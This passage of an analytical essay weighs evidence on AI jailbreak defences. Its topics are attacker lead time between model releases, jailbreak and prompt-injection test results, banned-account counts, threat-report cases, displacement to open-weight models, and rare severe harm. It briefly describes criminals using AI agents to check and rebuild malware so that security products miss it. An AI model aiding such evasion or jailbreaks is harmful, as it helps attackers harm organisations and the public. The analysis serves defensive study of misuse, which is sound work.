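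If the developer can keep each model secure for its first three months, until the next one arrives, the attacker is always one model behind and has an average lead of only 1.5 months. A defence that eventually fails can therefore still remove two-thirds of the advantage, which supports the optimists' view that delay is worthwhile. But these months measure capability, not damage, and a short lead could still matter a great deal if it included the ability to make a new kind of weapon.

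The Amazon bypass shows that a jailbreak of a very capable model can give attackers almost nothing new. On Anthropic's account, the researchers reached only abilities that even small, older models had. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for hacking would have been far more useful to attackers, because it would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Biology is a clearer example of a new model making jailbreaks more dangerous, since Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could provide help that malicious people could not find elsewhere.

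Comparing a jailbreak with current public tools makes sense when deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it is less suitable for judging whether the world is becoming safer. If public tools improve until they can do everything a jailbroken model can, the jailbreak's score falls to zero, but attackers are as capable as before and no longer need the jailbreak.

The comparison can also hide gradual change. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, makes attackers 10% more capable than they are with the tools already available, and every company considers 10% acceptable. If public tools catch up before each release, attackers will be about 2.6 times as capable after ten releases. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses this danger as "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

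A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2025, would show how far attackers' abilities had grown. But using it alone would also attribute to each new model abilities that attackers could get elsewhere, so a company might withhold a useful product without making anyone safer. Reporting a comparison with the moving baseline as well would avoid this problem, because it would show what a particular jailbreak adds.

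### What defenders can take to the next model

A developer does not have to start from nothing with each release. It can keep its constitution, its collection of known jailbreaks, its records of banned accounts and the staff who know how earlier attacks worked. A classifier that reads only text can guard a new model immediately, although it may miss harmful exchanges that the new model can interpret but the classifier cannot.

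Other layers are more closely tied to one model. The developer has to repeat refusal training whenever it trains a new model from scratch. It also has to refit a linear probe like the one in Anthropic's 2026 system, because the probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, which will usually mean something different in another model. The developer can reuse the training examples, so refitting the probe should take much less work than inventing it did.

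Attackers also keep their knowledge. They can try every publicly known technique on a new model the day it is released, while the developer is still learning how people will use it. The first weeks after a release may therefore be riskier than later months, unless the developer starts with a wide margin and narrows it later, as Anthropic did for biology.

FAR.AI's results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that some companies carry their defences forward. A new model is therefore unlikely to restart the contest completely, at least when the company keeps investing in safeguards and the attacks combine known techniques.

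It is harder to say whether defences improve between releases. Anthropic reports that testers found Fable 5's safeguards substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before it. But Fable 5 had a much wider safety margin for hacking requests than earlier models, which would have made it harder to jailbreak even with an equally accurate classifier. A fair comparison would set the old and new systems to block the same share of harmless requests and give equally skilled attackers the same time to break each one.

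Newer releases have already replaced the model in the June dispute. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a version that costs 20% less to use than Fable 5.1. If everything else stayed the same, including the safeguards, an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts.

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of risks from AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This general finding does not compare each model with its predecessor, so it cannot show whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to jailbreak than the model it replaced. It suggests that persistence still helps attackers against recent models, even in the areas where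 companies have invested most.

The tracker's figures for prompt injection, a different kind of attack, also show that being new doesn't guarantee that a model resists attack. With up to 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

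## What records of actual misuse show

Laboratory tests cannot show how often people misuse a model. Developers publish counts of banned accounts and descriptions of the misuse they have caught, and researchers have analysed large public collections of conversations. The dispute is over how many harmful uses succeed, and none of these sources gives that number.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

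| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which regions may use Claude, so a ban doesn't necessarily mean that someone used Claude to do harm. The August 2025 edition mentions only the usage policy, so some of the later growth in bans may come from a wider definition. A wider definition doesn't obviously explain the eightfold rise, though, because the wording stayed the same between the last two periods.

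A count of accounts can also overstate the number of attackers, because an attacker who opens a new account after every ban is counted each time. Faster bans can therefore raise the count without any additional attackers.

Even if every ban were for serious misuse, the count would mix three things:

bans ≈ accounts × share that break the rules × share of those caught

Suppose the number of accounts doubles, the share that break the rules falls by a third, and the share of rule-breakers caught rises from 20% to 60%. Bans would quadruple even though a smaller share of accounts broke the rules.

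The appeals offer some evidence about what changed in 2026. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. This could have happened because Anthropic started banning people on weaker evidence, in which case some of the rise in bans came from stricter enforcement, or because it started reviewing appeals more generously.

Anthropic's child-safety figures are hard to compare over time because the company changed both its detection methods and its unit of counting. In the first half of 2025, when it looked only for copies of known images, it sent 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. It later added classifiers that can recognise new images, and in the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports. The classifier for new images accounts for only 2,018 of those reports, so most of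 the increase must have another cause, such as more users or more abuse.

### Estimating what detection misses

*System Trust and Reporting* does not include the share of a model's answers that give harmful help, which would be a more useful figure. Estimating it from a random sample would require a very large one. If one answer in 100,000 gave serious help, someone who read 10,000 answers would have a 90% chance of finding none. A reasonably precise estimate would need about 100 cases, and finding them would take 10 million answers. Only a classifier can check that many, and it would miss the jailbreaks that are good at fooling classifiers.

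The number of accounts whose misuse goes undetected might be estimated the way ecologists count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through both automated safeguards and human investigations. Suppose the safeguards had found 600 accounts and the investigators 300, with 60 accounts on both lists. The safeguards would have caught a fifth of the accounts the investigators found. If they also caught a fifth of all accounts involved in such misuse, the total would be about 3,000, and Anthropic would have missed more than 2,000 of them.

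This method assumes the two searches are independent, but investigators often start from an automated alert, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate of missed accounts too low. Skilled attackers who evade both searches would lower the estimate further. Still, publishing the overlap would let outsiders estimate a rough minimum for the misuse that Anthropic fails to detect.

Anthropic used its analysis of the 832 accounts to improve its classifiers and to detect more kinds of high-risk behaviour. If it bans more hackers next year, part of the increase will probably come from these improvements.

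### What threat reports add

Threat reports describe a small number of cases in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The number of cases therefore depends on what its investigators find and consider worth publishing.

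The cases show that skilled groups use hosted models to do serious damage. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild any that was detected. Suspected members of a criminal collective called ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Each of these operations might add only a handful to the count of 11.4 million banned accounts.

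One of the criminals attacked other organisations for about three weeks using a stolen key, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Few records show how long misuse lasts before someone stops it. Threat reports can only include attacks that the developer eventually noticed. Attacks that nobody has noticed may still be going on, so the average duration of the known cases is probably shorter than the average for all cases.

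Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and notes that their safeguards greatly limit how much they help with it. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 65 days of the nine-month period because it launched in June and then spent nearly three weeks offline. Attackers may also have preferred Anthropic's older models for their looser safeguards.

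OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. This figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's count of banned accounts, because one network can include many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly covers scams and covert influence operations, in which people conceal who is behind a political campaign.

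Many of the requests in these operations look harmless on their own. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of one influence operation asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, tidy lists of usernames and write code for logging in to social media accounts. Requests like these need no jailbreak, so a developer could make jailbreaks much rarer and still record as many influence operations. It could also catch more operations without making jailbreaks harder to find.

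### Two million conversations

Researchers can study public conversations instead of relying on developers' investigations. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined 2.2 million of them and concluded that there is no endless arms race. Most of the conversations came from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of ordinary chatbot use. The rest included conversations shared online and records from two red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hackers' conference.

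Creo and colleagues used software that scores how toxic a text is. If the user's messages and the model's answers both scored above 0.5, they counted the conversation as a successful jailbreak. If only the user's messages did, they counted it as a failed attempt. This gave about 36,000 successes and 74,000 failures. They then sampled about 104,000 conversations, balanced as far as possible between collections and types, and measured how complex the language was in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary and how easily a computer could compress the text.

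To compare jailbreaks with normal conversations, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

where X is the score of a randomly chosen text from one group and Y the score of one from the other. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher, and 1 when every text in the first group outscores every text in the second. Across all the comparisons, the average was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where δ was 0.20, so a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

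Creo and colleagues could follow changes over time only in WildChat. Users' messages stayed about equally complex and equally toxic, while the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. They attribute the drop in toxicity to updates of OpenAI's models, and conclude that jailbreakers are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while defences improve. One drop after an update shows that a developer can reduce toxic answers, but it is weak evidence that defences improve steadily.

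Toxicity is also a poor measure of dangerous misuse. A polite request for help with a chemical weapon could score low and count as a normal conversation, while a user who swears at a chatbot and gets an insult back could count as a successful jailbreaker. The study is therefore better evidence about offensive language than about the harms developers worry about most.

You can't tell from a jailbreak's wording how much effort it took to find. A simple prompt can take a long search, just as an eight-character password can take years to guess. Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on its 2026 classifiers and found one serious way past them. Jailbreaks could become much harder to find without looking more complex, or much easier to find once somebody automates the search.

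Creo and colleagues also tested whether complexity follows a power law, in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. They found that it does not, and they take this as further evidence of a limit. But many other distributions also have no upper limit. In an exponential distribution, for instance, arbitrarily high values are possible but rare.

The biggest problem is that the data may include few skilled people who intend serious harm. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let researchers collect their conversations, so someone planning a serious crime had good reason to go elsewhere. Even if 100 experts had appeared among the 36,000 successes, they would have made up 0.3% of the group and barely changed its average. The conferences attracted skilled people, but they attended to find weaknesses, not to do harm.

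Creo and colleagues accept that their data show only what users tried at the time. They call the balance they found fragile, because researchers or other experts might develop a sophisticated jailbreak that ordinary users then copy. On that reading, the study supports a narrower claim than its title makes. The ordinary users in these collections did not write increasingly elaborate prompts, which is consistent with the optimists' view that most people give up easily.

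### When attackers go elsewhere

Misuse of a model can fall because attackers have moved to a different one, a shift that criminologists call displacement. Attackers can switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. One test found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but found them for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58. Attackers can also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding groups of attackers that appeared to use more than one company's models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that groups may use different models at different stages of an operation. If one company blocks such a group, the group may only have to move one stage of its work to another company's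 model.

Suppose people successfully misuse a model 1,000 times a month, and new safeguards cut this to 100. If attackers complete 700 of the 900 prevented misuses with another model, total misuse falls by 20%, from 1,000 to 800, even though the developer can truthfully report a 90% drop on its own model.

Counting cases understates the benefit if the other model is less capable. If misuse with it does half as much damage on average, total harm falls to the equivalent of 100 + 350 = 450 of the original misuses, a drop of 55%. In general, preventing Δ misuses reduces harm by

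Δ × (1 − d × h)

where d is the share that attackers complete elsewhere and h is the harm each one does there, compared with the harm it would have done with the original model. Safeguards help most when few attackers have an alternative, or when the alternative is much worse.

If open-weight models trail the best hosted models by six months on some kind of task, an attacker who cannot break the best hosted model today will be able to get similar help from a downloaded one in about six months. Perfect safeguards on every hosted model would therefore only delay this kind of misuse by six months. The delay is still valuable if people use it to repair software or prepare other defences. The lag may differ between tasks, so an average over many tasks could be misleading about hacking or biology.

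Displacement also makes the record of a single model hard to interpret over time. Misuse of a hosted model may fall as downloadable models catch up, because attackers no longer need a jailbreak. It may rise after a competitor improves its safeguards. Both can happen without any change to the hosted model or its own safeguards. Total misuse might stay constant while misuse of each model rises and falls.

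Records of how one model is misused can support the claim that layered safeguards keep misuse of that model low. Showing that they keep total misuse low would also require records from every other model that attackers might use instead, including open-weight models, whose developers cannot see what people do with them.

### The comparison with payment cards

Payment-card fraud shows what can be learned from better records. Banks and fraudsters have been adapting to each other for decades, and European authorities publish how much fraudsters take. The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from two European Central Bank (ECB) publications, ECB (2021) and *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*. The later figures come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the ECB.

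| Period | Fraud as a share of the value of card payments |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.036% |
| 2020 | 0.036% |
| 2021 | 0.028% |
| January–June 2022 | 0.026% |
| July–December 2022 | 0.033% |
| January–June 2023 | 0.033% |
| July–December 2023 | 0.034% |
| January–June 2024 | 0.034% |
| July–December 2024 | 0.031% |

The figures up to 2021 come from card companies. The later ones come from banks and other payment providers and cover a slightly different group of countries, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. The authorities also advise caution about trends in the later set, which covers only three years. Even so, a 2019 prediction that the rate would stay at 0.036% would never have been off by as much as 40%. The highest rate on record up to 2021 was 0.048%, in 2008, according to The Paypers' *European Central Bank reveals sharp decline in card fraud*.

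This rate stayed within a fairly narrow range while the methods of fraud changed. Fraud with counterfeit cards in shops and cash machines fell by 37% in 2020 and another 42% in 2021, as card terminals improved. European rules then made banks require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for many online payments. Fraudsters responded by targeting exempt payments and by tricking people into approving payments themselves. Card fraud therefore looks roughly stationary over these years, since new techniques replaced old ones and the average fraud rate stayed similar.

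The steady rate is visible partly because victims report their losses. They see the missing money on a bank statement and usually have to report it to get it back. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) generally limits a customer's loss to €50 when a card is lost, stolen or misused, although the EBA has confirmed that the limit does not apply to someone who was grossly negligent. The protection is less complete in practice, since customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024, but most people still have a reason to report.

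Payment providers must also send their fraud figures to the authorities, who know the total value of payments and so can calculate a fraud rate. Individual losses are small because cards have spending limits. In 2021, about 24 million fraudulent card transactions came to €1.53 billion, or roughly €64 each. With so many small losses, the average varies little by chance.

The same records also show some of what happens when fraudsters go elsewhere. Card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the extra identity checks may not be required, had a fraud rate about 17 times that of domestic payments. Fraud by bank transfer grew by 24% in 2024, while card fraud grew by 4%. Fraud across all kinds of payment rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 (EBA, 2025), and most of the increase was outside card payments.

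Records of AI misuse lack nearly all of these advantages. A person who receives a fraudulent email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one, and someone who used a jailbreak to write it has no reason to report it. Developers choose their own definitions of misuse and count different things. No authority combines records from hosted models with evidence about open-weight ones, so nobody can easily tell whether misuse has fallen or just moved to other models. The damage from a single misuse also has no fixed limit.

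Card fraud shows that an endless contest can produce a fairly predictable average. It is unclear whether AI misuse has one too, because a steady rate would be very hard to see in the available records.

### Rare and severe harm

Even an accurate misuse rate would not measure how harmful each case is. Suppose a model contributes to 1,000 misuses a month, which cause an average of one unit of harm each. If safeguards stop 90% of them but the remaining 100 average ten units each, the total harm is still 1,000 units. This could happen if safeguards mainly stop amateurs, or if a more capable model makes each successful jailbreak more dangerous.

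Averages are even less reliable when most of the harm comes from very rare cases. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 misuses do one unit of damage and the other does a million. The true average is about 1,001 units. A record of 500 misuses would have a 61% chance of containing no severe case. The average calculated from it would then be one unit, about a thousand times too low, even if every entry were accurate.

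A long period without a disaster does put a limit on how common disasters are, but a surprisingly weak one. If they happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record is

r ≈ 3/T

After three years without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as one a year. It would take about 300 years without one to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one a century. Fable 5's 65 days without a known malicious hacking operation are consistent with a rate of up to about 17 a year, even assuming that Anthropic would have detected every one.

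Ten models with three clean years each would together provide 30 years of evidence only if their risks were similar and they shared no undiscovered weakness.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced it had disrupted a Russian influence operation in Latin America that it rated "Category 5", the first it had disrupted at that level of severity. The harm was still far short of a disaster. A year earlier, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks without finding one this severe. Even if all 40 had been influence operations, that record would have been consistent with a chance of up to about 7% that the next one would be this severe, so the first Category 5 case was no reason to think that the underlying risk had changed.

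The rating covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI says the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases it did not see them use its models to create material for the campaign. They might have run a similar operation without ChatGPT. A record of severe events would therefore need to estimate both the damage from each event and the model's contribution to it.

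These calculations also assume a constant rate, which is unlikely as models become more capable. Years without a biological attack involving weaker models are little evidence of how often people would succeed with a model as capable as Fable 5.
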